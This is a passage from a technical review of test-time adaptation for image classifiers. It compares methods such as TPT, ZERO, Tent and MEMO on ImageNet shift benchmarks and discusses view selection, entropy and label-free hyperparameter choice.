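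Agreement between papers can be misleading too. Deng and colleagues' baseline results for ViT-Base closely match those of Niu and colleagues, but they used the same code and copied the settings for Tent, SAR and FOA. The match shows that the code gives repeatable results but is not an independent check on the methods.

Huang and colleagues also report two different averages for natural shifts. In their main table, TPS averages 63.01% and TPT 59.91% over the four shifted sets. In their text, the averages are 64.46% and 61.70%, which are correct only if ordinary ImageNet is included as a fifth set. TPS scores higher either way, but the higher averages partly measure accuracy on images with no shift.

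### The gap to ordinary ImageNet

Huang and colleagues also tested every adapted model on ordinary ImageNet, so each method's gains can be compared with and without distribution shift. Subtracting the average gain on the four shifted sets from the gain on ordinary images gives the change in the accuracy gap between them. TPT gained 2.13 points on ordinary images and 2.71 under shift, which narrowed the gap by 0.58 points. TDA gained 1.71 points on ordinary images and 1.30 under shift, which widened it by 0.41 points.

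| Method | Gain on ordinary ImageNet | Average gain under shift | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 9.5 | – |
| TPT | +2.13 | +2.71 | 8.9 | −0.6 |
| TDA | +1.71 | +1.30 | 9.9 | +0.4 |
| TPS | +3.57 | +5.81 | 7.3 | −2.2 |
| OnZeta | +4.40 | +2.66 | 11.3 | +1.7 |
| Panda | −0.86 | +0.10 | 8.6 | −1.0 |

TPT would get most of its 2.71-point gain without any distribution shift, since only about a fifth of it exceeds what TPT gained on ordinary images. For TPS, that share is nearly two-fifths. ImageNet-A contributes heavily to both methods' gains, with 4.25 points for TPT and 10.57 for TPS. TDA's average gain depends on ImageNet-Sketch, where it gained 2.49 points. Over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 alone, its average gain is 0.90 points.

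TDA improved accuracy on every set in the table, so its wider gap does not mean it is harmful. OnZeta is a clearer example, because it gained almost as much under shift as TPT and has the widest gap only because its accuracy on ordinary images was the highest of all 23 methods. Panda, which compares ordinary views with deliberately damaged ones, has a smaller gap than TPT mainly because it lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

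In Niu and colleagues' results, CoTTA also reduces ViT-Base's accuracy gap between ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, from 9.8 points to 8.5, but only because accuracy on ordinary images falls by 1.3 points.

An equivalent calculation isn't possible for MEMO because Zhang and colleagues don't report the adapted model's result on ordinary ImageNet. MEMO lowered the error by 1.9 points on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 without any distribution shift, so some of its gains on ImageNet-R may also be general improvement.

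Changes in Huang and colleagues' gap are also more meaningful than its size. Unadapted CLIP scores 73.98% on ImageNet-R and 66.72% on ordinary ImageNet, so its gap on ImageNet-R is negative. Renditions are unlikely to be easier to classify than photographs, so CLIP probably chose among 200 classes on ImageNet-R and 1,000 on ordinary ImageNet, although the paper's main text does not say so. In that case, the average gap of 9.5 points understates the effect of the shift, because CLIP had fewer classes to choose from on two of the four shifted sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

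## Whether the gain comes from extra views, view selection or the parameter update

TPT and MEMO make altered copies, or views, of an image, average the model's predictions over them and then update the model. TPT also discards the views on which the model is least sure. Any of these steps could produce a gain on ImageNet-A. In experiments that vary one step at a time, nearly all of them with CLIP, well-chosen views can provide most of the gain before any update. The update does raise TPT's own score, probably by moving its answer towards the one those views already favoured.

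### ZERO replaces the update with a vote

A simple way to test the update is to leave it out. Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024), in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, did this with ZERO, which works as follows:

1. It makes 63 random crops and flips of the image and adds the original, which gives 64 views.
2. CLIP predicts class probabilities for each view.
3. ZERO keeps the 30% of views with the lowest entropy, about 19 of them.
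4. Each remaining view casts one vote for its most probable class, and the class with the most votes wins.

The name ZERO refers to the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-scoring class in each view gets all the probability, so averaging the predictions amounts to counting votes. If two classes tie, ZERO goes through the remaining views, most confident first, until one breaks the tie.

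Voting across views and averaging their probabilities can pick different classes. If one view gives two classes probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) and two other views each give (0.4, 0.6), the average is (0.58, 0.42), which favours class 1, but class 2 wins the vote by two to one. Farina and colleagues prefer the vote because CLIP tends to be overconfident on cropped images.

They give two reasons for dropping the update. The first is that it rarely changes which class has the highest average probability over the views. They prove that this top class stays the same if the update reduces the entropy to zero and the class still has some probability afterwards. This follows almost immediately, since only one class has any probability at zero entropy. TPT takes a single step and does not get close to zero entropy, so the measurements are more informative than the proof. TPT's update left the top class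 unchanged on 95.6% of ImageNet-A images, 96.8% of ImageNet-R images and 94.9% of ImageNet-V2 images. On ImageNet-A, the step could therefore change the accuracy of the averaged prediction by at most 4.5 percentage points, and only if all the changed predictions went from wrong to right or all went from right to wrong.

The second reason is that many predictions together are more reliable than one. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if there are two classes and seven independent predictions are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. But views of one photograph are not independent, because the crops overlap and an unusual object looks unusual in all of them. Farina and colleagues acknowledge this. They checked the benefit by pooling predictions over different photographs of the same class, grouped by their true labels. Errors on different photographs are probably less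 alike than errors on crops of one photograph, so this check is likely to overstate the benefit for a single image.

### ZERO and TPT on the same test sets

The table shows accuracy in percent for the same version of CLIP. The first pair of results comes from Farina and colleagues and the second from the TTABC benchmark of Huang and colleagues.

| Test set | No adaptation | TPT (Farina) | ZERO (Farina) | TPT (TTABC) | ZERO (TTABC) |
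|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 66.72 | 68.98 | 69.31 | 68.85 | 68.94 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.86 | 63.45 | 64.16 | 63.06 | 63.26 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.87 | 54.77 | 59.61 | 52.12 | 56.08 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98 | 77.06 | 77.22 | 76.52 | 76.67 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.08 | 47.94 | 48.40 | 47.94 | 47.72 |
| Average of the four shifted sets | 57.20 | 60.81 | 62.35 | 59.91 | 60.93 |

ZERO has the higher average in both comparisons, but nearly all of its lead in TTABC comes from ImageNet-A. On the other three shifted sets, the two methods differ by an average of 0.04 points. The results are therefore much better evidence that CLIP loses no accuracy on these sets without the update than they are that voting is superior.

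ZERO keeps 30% of the views and TPT keeps 10%, but this difference does not explain ZERO's lead. When Farina and colleagues lowered ZERO's share to 10%, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose to 61.35%. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) report in *On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* that MTA, which also makes no parameter update, surpasses prompt-based methods. In TTABC, MTA averages 60.77% on the four shifted sets.

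ZERO does worse when the views are poor. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it scores 37.20% in TTABC, compared with 42.04% for TPT and 42.02% for unadapted CLIP. Farina and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on this dataset falls from 42.0% on the original images to 35.2% on confident crops of them. Across nine other specialised datasets, ZERO gained most where cropping reduced CLIP's accuracy least, with a rank correlation of 0.95. ZERO also lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.51% to 22.95%, while TPT barely changes it, at 25.55%.

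TPT answers from the original image, which gives it some protection from damaged views, as it did for MEMO on blurred CIFAR-10 images.

### More views, a stricter filter and more steps

Huang and colleagues also varied the parts of TPT and TPS on ImageNet-A. With a single update step, increasing the number of views raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. They then kept the number of views fixed and varied the share that the entropy filter keeps.

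| Share of views kept | TPT accuracy (%) | TPS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.07 | 50.75 |
| 75% | 49.65 | 52.12 |
| 50% | 50.24 | 54.51 |
| 25% | 51.55 | 57.17 |
| 10% | 52.03 | 58.47 |

Unadapted CLIP scores 47.87%. TPT gains 1.20 points over this without the filter and another 2.96 with it. The filter's effect does not depend much on how confidence is measured. When Huang and colleagues ranked views by the probability of the most likely class instead of by entropy, TPT scored 51.72% and TPS 56.89%.

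In a third experiment, they let each method take more steps on every image. The times are for the whole of ImageNet-A.

| Steps per image | TPT accuracy (%) | TPT time (seconds) | TPS accuracy (%) | TPS time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.03 | 1,546 | 58.47 | 1,263 |
| 2 | 53.69 | 2,733 | 58.87 | 1,265 |
| 5 | 54.91 | 6,285 | 59.16 | 2,262 |
| 10 | 55.96 | 12,142 | 59.17 | 4,428 |
| 20 | 56.11 | 23,943 | 59.21 | 8,756 |

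Huang and colleagues conclude that the views matter more than the optimisation. Their figures support this for TPS, which gains less than one point from 19 extra steps. For TPT, however, the extra steps add 4.1 points, slightly more than the extra views (3.8) or the filter (3.0). That gain is still small given that the steps take about 15 times as long.

These experiments cannot show what TPT would achieve without an update, because every version includes one. But TPT answers from the original image, and information from the extra views can affect that answer only through the update. Without it, TPT would give the same answer as unadapted CLIP. TPT's score at a fiftieth of the default learning rate confirms this. With the views and filter unchanged, it is 48.09%, only 0.22 points above unadapted CLIP.

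View quality also determines whether repeated updates help or harm. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting TPT's prompt, accuracy fell from 50.6% on the first 500 images to 3.3% on the last 500. When they then used the test labels to keep only the views CLIP classified correctly, accuracy stayed between 58.8% and 66.7%. Replacing a fifth of those views with misclassified ones lowered average accuracy only from about 62.5% to 60.0%, but replacing half cut accuracy to 1.8% by the second group of 500. The scores with only correct views are not a realistic target, because using labels to choose views also leaks the right answers into the prompt.

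### Measuring each step on its own

Sukumar and Thayasiyam separated the steps more cleanly in their 2026 audit. They stored CLIP's features for a fixed set of views, then changed the selection, the aggregation or the gradient step while holding the other two constant. Aggregation here means combining the selected views into one prediction. These are the contributions on ImageNet-A:

| Step | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
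|---|---|
| Selecting the confident views | +18.94 |
| Aggregating their predictions | +2.13 |
| Gradient step | −0.03 |

The gradient step had no detectable effect in a paired test, which considers only the images where results differ with and without the step. Switching aggregation rules gained at most 0.20 points, so it probably matters little that ZERO uses a vote instead of an average.

The 18.94-point gain from selection is larger than the total gain of any method in TTABC on ImageNet-A, where the best, TPS, gains 10.57 points. It can be this large because the audit compares selected views with unselected views, not with unadapted CLIP. The paper illustrates the gap as a rise from 40% to 59%, which would put unselected views well below the 47.9% that CLIP scores on the original images. Some crops cover as little as 8% of the picture and may miss the object entirely. A good part of the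 18.94 points therefore comes from removing bad views that the method itself created.

That also helps explain why the filter improved TPT by only 2.96 points in TTABC. A bad crop directly affects the answer in the audit, where the answer is the averaged prediction, but in TPT it can affect the answer only through a small change to the prompt. The two studies also made their views differently, which may account for some of the gap.

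### Why one step can look useless when 20 steps help

An update changes both the average prediction over the views and the prediction for the original image. The audit measures the average, but TPT uses the prediction for the original image. The update can therefore improve TPT's accuracy without changing the accuracy of the average.

Suppose the selected views give average probabilities of (0.60, 0.40) for classes 1 and 2, while the original image gets (0.35, 0.65). The update therefore strengthens class 1. After one step, the original image might get (0.45, 0.55), so TPT still answers class 2. After several more steps, it might get (0.55, 0.45), and TPT answers class 1. A method that answers from the views' average would answer class 1 without any update.

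If this explanation is right, TPT's accuracy should rise with more steps and level off near the accuracy of a method that answers from the views directly. In Huang and colleagues' tests, TPT levels off at 56.1% on ImageNet-A, and ZERO scores 56.08%. The match is partly luck, since ZERO keeps more views and counts votes, but it fits the explanation well. A direct test would record both predictions after every step.

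TPS is the main reason to be cautious about dismissing updates altogether. It uses gradient descent and has the highest average on the shifted sets in TTABC. But it starts with better class vectors than ZERO does, built from many phrase templates and GPT-4 descriptions. At a fiftieth of its usual learning rate, TPS scores 51.96% on ImageNet-A, about four points above unadapted CLIP, and the descriptions probably account for most of that gain. ZERO also benefits from better phrases. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 59.61% to 62.75% when Farina and colleagues gave it seven hand-written templates. A fair test of TPS's update would compare it with a vote that uses the same class vectors.

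### MEMO's step and the averaged prediction

Sukumar and Thayasiyam found no benefit from MEMO's update step in 54 configurations, which covered two groups of parameters and nine learning rates spanning four orders of magnitude. They included MEMO to check that their result was not specific to tuning a prompt.

The audit does not show that MEMO's update is useless. It measured the prediction averaged over views, not MEMO's final prediction, which comes from the original image. Its result is also unsurprising, since the update mostly strengthens the class that already has the highest average probability. On ImageNet-R, MEMO's final predictions were more accurate than the averaged predictions for all three networks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

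The results with CLIP suggest a stronger baseline for MEMO. Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with averaging the network's predictions over all the views, including bad ones. Averaging over only the confident views might close some of the gap to MEMO on ImageNet-R without changing the network.

### How well entropy identifies the useful views

If selection matters most, a better way to select views could bring a large gain. Sukumar and Thayasiyam estimate how large by looking at reducible errors, in which the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one view gives the right class. Between 49% and 73% of errors are reducible, depending on the dataset and model.

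They also built an oracle that uses the true label to select views and keeps as many as the ordinary filter. The table shows percent accuracy for CLIP with a vision transformer and with a ResNet-50.

| Test set and image network | Entropy filter | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, vision transformer | 61.5 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 | 32.4 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet-R, vision transformer | 77.8 | 90.2 |
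| Ordinary ImageNet, vision transformer | 69.6 | 85.6 |

The oracle gives an upper limit that a practical method may not get near. With 64 varied crops, the model may classify one correctly by luck, and the oracle can select that crop because it has access to the correct label.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to test how well entropy ranks the views. For one image, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct view has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on average. Suppose the correct views have entropies of 0.4 and 1.2, and the incorrect ones 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. The correct view has the lower entropy in three of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.5.

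Over all images, entropy has an AUC of 0.788 with the vision transformer and 0.738 with the ResNet-50. On reducible errors, it falls to 0.503 and 0.501. Confident views of an image tend to agree, so choosing images on which the average is wrong might also choose images on which the confident views happen to be wrong, which alone could lower the AUC. The researchers therefore split each image's 64 views at random into two halves, using one to decide whether the image was a reducible error and the other to compute the AUC. In all 12 runs, the AUC was within 0.003 of its value without the split.

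The split rules out a coincidence among particular views, but both halves still show the same image. If CLIP confidently mistakes an unusual teapot for a helmet, it will probably do so in both halves. When selecting by entropy yields good views, the averaged prediction is usually right, so the image does not count as an error. Any selection rule would look weak on the images where it had failed. The AUC of about 0.5 shows that entropy can do little to correct the remaining errors, but not that another rule would work better.

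Entropy is also slightly useful for selecting views of these images. Under the same split, selecting views by entropy gave 20.15% accuracy on reducible errors, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for the oracle. Entropy selection thus achieved about 4.5% of the oracle's improvement over random selection. Sukumar and Thayasiyam had first claimed that entropy was uninformative on these images, but they list this claim among their hypotheses that the tests refuted.

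Huang and colleagues call entropy a reliable signal because it has a strong negative correlation with accuracy across batches of images (−0.929). The two findings are compatible because entropy is good at telling easy images from hard ones, whereas TPT and ZERO use it to choose between views of the same image.

One weakness of entropy is that it ignores which class a view favours. A view that is 90% sure of "dog" can have the same entropy as one that is 90% sure of "truck". Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how much this matters by training two selectors on the views' probabilities, identical except that one received the probabilities sorted by size and the other received them in class order. Keeping the class order raised accuracy by an average of 8.60 points and helped in all 40 combinations of dataset and model. The result shows that class order carries useful information, but both selectors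 needed labels for training, so it doesn't show that a method could use that information without them.

Crop size can also help select views, and it takes less computation because it is already known when the view is made. A larger crop is more likely to contain the object. Sukumar and Thayasiyam combined a ranking by crop area with the ranking by entropy. This raised accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets and increased the average from 63.2% to 64.2%. The gain was 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, 0.5 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-A.

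That comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because the researchers tuned its two settings on four-fifths of each test set before scoring the remaining fifth, but left the entropy filter at its published setting. They also found that the AUC of crop area on reducible errors predicts which datasets will benefit, with a rank correlation of 0.949. They call this measurement label-free, but computing it requires knowing which views are correct. Crop area's AUC on reducible errors averages only 0.510, where chance is 0.5, so it also leaves most of the view-selection problem unsolved.

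### Why lowering entropy can help at all

Tent makes no altered views, so neither extra views nor view selection explains its gains. Its parameter update matters, since it lowers the error on ImageNet-C well below what recomputing statistics achieves alone. The usual explanation is that confident predictions are more often right, so the model learns from its correct answers. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing the correct answers.

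In one experiment, researchers split ImageNet images with a medium level of Gaussian noise into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. They removed every image from the adaptation set that the unadapted model classified correctly, about 45% of the total, and ran Tent on the rest. In stricter versions, they also removed images whose true class was among the model's top few predictions.

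| Images removed before adaptation | Gain on the separate images (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 |
| Those the model classified correctly | 10.50 |
| Those with the true class among its top ten guesses | 7.88 |

Tent kept 85% of its gain when it adapted only on images that the model had initially misclassified. The model's predictions on the excluded images were also more confident, with an average entropy of 1.85 compared with 2.84 for the full set. So Tent does not work mainly by reinforcing correct predictions. A plausible reason is that all the images contain the same noise, so correcting the network's response to noise on a misclassified image also helps with other noisy images.

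Press and colleagues explain the gains by changes in how the features cluster. They followed ResNet-50 models through 50,000 Tent updates on three collections of corrupted images, measuring how tightly the features cluster and how far the clusters lie from each class's average features on ordinary ImageNet images. In the first phase, the clusters tighten but stay close to those averages, and accuracy rises. In the second, the clusters keep tightening but drift away, so the classifier head, which does not change, no longer fits them, and accuracy falls.

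The measurements fit this account. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so tighter clusters alone do not guarantee better accuracy. In the first phase, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the change in clustering. In the second, it had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in distance from the ordinary class averages. These are correlations, and Press and colleagues did not prevent the drift on its own to see whether accuracy would hold up. The length of the first phase varied with the data, so no fixed number of updates is safe for every dataset.

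Despite the removal test, choosing images carefully may still help methods like Tent. When Huang and colleagues adapted CLIP to the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, Tent raised accuracy from 25.51% to 26.94%. SAR, which skips high-entropy images, reached 31.62%, and DeYO, which also checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape, reached 34.98%. Leaving out unreliable images may do more to delay the second phase than to produce the early gain, although neither study tests this.

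This account applies less well to MEMO and TPT, which reset after each image. The resets should keep them out of the second phase, but also prevent them from benefiting from the first in the same way. Tent can adapt to noise using an image it misclassifies and keep that update for the next image. MEMO and TPT discard their updates, so the information that corrects a prediction has to come from views of that one image.

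## Choosing settings when there are no labels

Press and colleagues found that accuracy under Tent first rises and then starts to fall at a point that depends on the data. A user therefore needs a learning rate and a number of update steps that stop adaptation before accuracy falls. Developers normally try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on labelled validation images, but they can't measure accuracy on an unlabelled stream. The stream also passes only once, so by the time a user discovers that the learning rate was too high, the model has already given wrong answers. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) count one setting to choose for T3A (the support size $M$), two for Tent, four for MEMO and six for EATA.

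### How much accuracy depends on the settings

Zhao and colleagues used their benchmark, TTAB, to rerun Tent and SHOT on CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise. SHOT, which combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels, updates the whole feature extractor. They tried five learning rates with one to five update steps per batch. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 25 combinations.

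| Learning rate | Tent, 1 step | Tent, 3 steps | Tent, 5 steps | SHOT, 1 step | SHOT, 3 steps | SHOT, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 70.7 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 57.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 11.5 |

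Over all 25 combinations, Tent's accuracy ranges from 14.5% to 73.7%. SHOT's ranges from 9.7%, about the level of random guessing with ten classes, to 74.1%. The learning rates span a factor of 100, and a careful user would probably avoid the highest, but much smaller mistakes can also lower accuracy sharply. With three steps, doubling Tent's learning rate from 0.005 to 0.01 lowers its accuracy from 70.8% to 38.5%.

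The best learning rate also depends on the number of steps. Of the five learning rates, 0.005 is the best for Tent with one step, but with five steps at that rate Tent loses more than half its accuracy. Tent and SHOT also need different learning rates. With one step, Tent beats SHOT by 15.5 points at 0.005, while SHOT beats Tent by 4.4 points at 0.001. Their best scores differ by only 0.4 points, so a comparison at one shared learning rate could make either method look clearly better.

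### Why the best model for one batch can harm the next

In another set of SHOT runs, accuracy was 69.2% with one step per batch, 70.9% with three and 68.4% with five. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to over-adaptation to earlier batches. If too many steps cause the drop, true labels might seem to prevent it by showing when to stop.

The researchers tested this with SHOT. For each batch, they took up to 50 update steps, kept every intermediate version of the model, and used the true labels to pick the version that was most accurate on that batch. They then started the next batch from that version. Accuracy was higher than with fixed settings for the first several batches but then quickly fell. The same happened with Tent and with NOTE, a method designed for streams in which similar images arrive together.

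The rule uses the labels only to rank the versions on the current batch. Suppose the model gets 49 of 64 images right after two steps and 50 right after 40 steps. The rule picks the 40-step version, even though the extra correct answer may be luck and the 38 extra steps have moved the model much further from its original state. The next batch then starts from that version. The version from before the update is always a candidate, so the rule can't lower accuracy on the current batch, but after several such choices all the candidates may be poor. Doing well over the whole stream can require accepting slightly lower accuracy on the current batch.

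Zhao and colleagues also tried two ways to limit the drift: penalizing changes to important parameters and randomly restoring some original values. Both helped somewhat, but they added settings that needed tuning. TTAB therefore reports results for most methods under two protocols, both with oracle selection. The first resets the model after every batch, which removes the dependence between batches but discards anything useful the model has learned. The second keeps the updates and searches a grid of learning rates and step counts. These results estimate what a method could achieve with nearly ideal settings, so they are probably better than what a user would get.

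### Where published settings come from

Iwasawa and Matsuo chose T3A's support size $M$ on held-out images from the training domains, a rule known as training-domain validation. They chose Tent's learning rate and step count the same way, from six combinations. But the base model already handles the training domains well, so its pseudo-labels are mostly right there. A value of $M$ that works with good pseudo-labels may let in too many mistakes on an unfamiliar domain.

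They also repeated the comparison with oracle selection, which chooses settings using labels from 20% of the test domain. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the four domain-generalisation datasets for networks that kept batch normalisation.

| Network and selection rule | No adaptation | T3A | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, training-domain validation | 64.0 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-18, oracle selection | 64.0 | 64.6 | 64.7 |
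| ResNet-50, training-domain validation | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-50, oracle selection | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.1 |

On the ResNet-18, Tent appears not to help under the first rule but does slightly better than T3A under the second. Iwasawa and Matsuo conclude that the two methods are comparable under oracle selection and that choosing settings is harder for methods that use gradient descent. The ResNet-18 results support this, but on the ResNet-50, T3A's lead grows from 0.5 to 0.7 points with oracle selection. The ranking therefore changes on only one of the two networks, and the differences are small.

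For MEMO, Zhang and colleagues took the batch-normalisation weight $N=16$ from earlier work by Schneider and colleagues. They used one gradient step because it was enough to improve accuracy and takes less computation than several. They turned off batch-normalisation mixing for the ResNeXt-101 WSL model and report that mixing harms it on ImageNet-A. Schneider and colleagues had already reported the same problem, so this choice could have been made without test labels.

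Default settings can also make a baseline look weaker than it is. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of AdaContrast, which combines pseudo-labels with a loss that compares features of altered images. Its developers reported that it beat Tent on new datasets, but they ran Tent with its default settings. Rusak and colleagues expect a properly tuned Tent would have done better.

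Some researchers choose settings on held-out corruptions. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions for testing and four more for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation and spatter. Rusak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data on these four, then used the same values on the other ImageNet-based test sets. With this procedure, entropy minimisation on a ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 51.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 53.5 for the published version of Tent, which uses the same loss. EATA, a later method with more settings, scored 51.2. Part of the improvement over Tent may come from extra passes through the test images, which aren't possible when predictions are needed immediately.

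ImageNet-C's test corruptions resemble the development ones, so ImageNet-R is a harder check. On ImageNet-R, the tuned settings lowered the ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 56.1% with entropy minimisation and to 54.1% with a form of pseudo-labelling designed to tolerate wrong labels. But on infographics, adapting with these settings raised the error of EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network, from 77.9% to 94.3%. Rusak and colleagues suspect that its pseudo-labels for these images were too poor. They also warn that their methods become unstable over long periods of adaptation and that their selection rule may not prevent this for every shift.

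### Measures that replace accuracy

A label-free measure would let a user choose settings using only the test images. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested several such measures, along with others that use labels from elsewhere. They compared seven methods, including MEMO but not T3A, on five datasets in batches of ten images. For most methods they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, which controls how much earlier gradients affect each step. They tried eight more combinations for EATA and SAR because those methods have additional settings.

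The measures work as follows:

- Ordinary accuracy is the adapted model's accuracy on labelled images without the shift.
- Transfer from another dataset uses the settings that gave the highest accuracy there. For ImageNet-C, the other dataset was CIFAR-100-C, and for the rest it was ImageNet-C.
- Entropy favours the settings that give the most confident predictions.
- Consistency favours settings under which predictions change little when the image is altered.
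- Neighbourhood density favours settings under which images with similar predictions have features close together.

The researchers also tested choosing settings using 100 randomly selected labelled test images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, rounded to a tenth of a percent. The unadapted ResNet-50 scores 18.0%.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Another dataset | Entropy | Consistency | Density | 100 labels | Oracle |
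|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 28.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| EATA | 28.9 | 14.6 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| SAR | 27.1 | 28.7 | 8.4 | 31.2 | 27.1 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 3.9 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| MEMO | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 25.0 |

EATA has the highest accuracy with oracle selection, 4.6 points above Tent. With settings from another dataset, it is less accurate than the unadapted model and 16.5 points below Tent. Cygert and colleagues argue that oracle selection favours methods with more settings, since each extra setting adds combinations to try against the test labels.

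Choosing settings by lowest entropy fails for Tent, EATA and SAR because these methods already minimise entropy. A high learning rate can lower entropy by making the model assign every image to the same class with near certainty, and selection by entropy would then favour that learning rate. In the EATA runs, accuracy rose as entropy fell up to a point, then dropped as entropy fell further. Selection by entropy does find the best settings for AdaContrast, which does not minimise it. Selection by consistency fails for AdaContrast because the method already trains the model to give similar predictions for altered copies of an image.

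Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest using consistency for methods that minimise entropy, and density for AdaContrast, MEMO and a similar method called RMT. They report that this usually comes within a few points of oracle selection. However, they tested the suggestion on the same results they drew it from, and there are large exceptions. On ImageNet-C, for example, following it leaves EATA 12.6 points below its best score.

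Cygert and colleagues found no label-free measure that reliably chose good settings. Across 30 combinations of method and dataset, they compared each choice with the median result, which indicates what an arbitrary choice might achieve. Settings chosen by entropy matched or beat the median in only eight cases, and those chosen by consistency and by density each did so in 13. Settings taken from another dataset did so in 22 cases, and settings chosen using 100 labels did so in 24.

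Choosing settings with 100 labeled images came within about one percentage point of oracle selection in most cases. At 50% accuracy, an estimate from 100 images has a standard error of five percentage points, but testing every candidate on the same images reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. A collapsed model is also obvious even in a small sample.

Transfer worked best when the base model was the same. Settings chosen on ImageNet-C matched oracle selection on ImageNet-R for five methods and fell 0.04 points short for MEMO. The base model was a ResNet-50 on both datasets, whereas the network also changed in the less successful transfer from CIFAR-100-C to ImageNet-C. Exact matches are more likely with so few candidate settings, but the result supports Rusak and colleagues' use of corruptions to choose settings for ImageNet-R.

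Settings that work well on a stream of normal length can still be harmful on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.68% accuracy with settings from another dataset, compared with 60.36% with oracle selection. For AdaContrast on ImageNet-R, selecting settings by density matched oracle selection at the normal length but gave only 7.43% when the stream was ten times as long. To choose a learning rate, a user would need to know roughly how long the model will run.

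MEMO is much less sensitive to how its settings are chosen. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy varied by less than two points across the selection measures, even though the candidate learning rates differed by a factor of 64. MEMO resets after every image, so a bad update can affect only one prediction. It ranked fourth when settings were chosen using test labels (oracle selection), but first or second with each of the measures that replace those labels. It was also about ten times slower than the other methods.

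These tests also included MEMO on ImageNet-V2, a dataset on which Zhang and colleagues did not test it. MEMO raised accuracy from 58.7% to between 62.0% and 63.1%, depending on whether the researchers chose its settings by ordinary accuracy, transfer, entropy or consistency. Tent gained at most 0.2 points, even with oracle selection. MEMO's gain does not require a shift common to all the images, and much of it may be a general improvement that would also appear on ordinary ImageNet.

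### Predicting accuracy from agreement between models

Two models agree on an image if they predict the same class, so measuring their agreement requires no labels. For many shifts, models' accuracies on ordinary and shifted images follow a simple relation, and the agreement rates of pairs of models follow the same one. If $A$ is accuracy on ordinary images and $A'$ is accuracy on shifted ones, then approximately

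$$\Phi^{-1}(A')=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A)+b$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A user can estimate the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ from agreement rates on both kinds of image, then use them to predict accuracy under the shift. For example, with $a=0.8$ and $b=-0.3$, a model with 95% accuracy on ordinary images should get about 84.5% on shifted ones, and a model with 90% should get about 76.6%.

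The relation can be weak for unadapted models. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, a straight line explains less than 40% of the variation in either accuracy or agreement. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the line explains nearly all of the variation after Tent. Averaged over the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the error of one version of the prediction method fell from 5.87 points before adaptation to 0.77 after Tent. On ImageNet-C it fell less, from 5.95 to 4.57 points.

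Kim and colleagues explain this by showing that, for linear classifiers, the relation holds exactly if the shift changes only the scale of each class's average feature and of the spread around it, leaving the average's direction and the spread's shape unchanged. The class averages for noisy and ordinary images had a cosine similarity of 0.69 without adaptation and about 0.99 after batch-normalisation adaptation or Tent. The remaining shift can still be large, so accuracy can be low even when the prediction is reliable.

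If the slope is positive, the settings with the highest accuracy on ordinary images should also be best on shifted ones. Kim and colleagues tested this rule with Tent by varying one choice at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the selected model fell below the best candidate. Information maximisation is a label-free measure that, like entropy, favours confident predictions, but only if they are spread over many classes.

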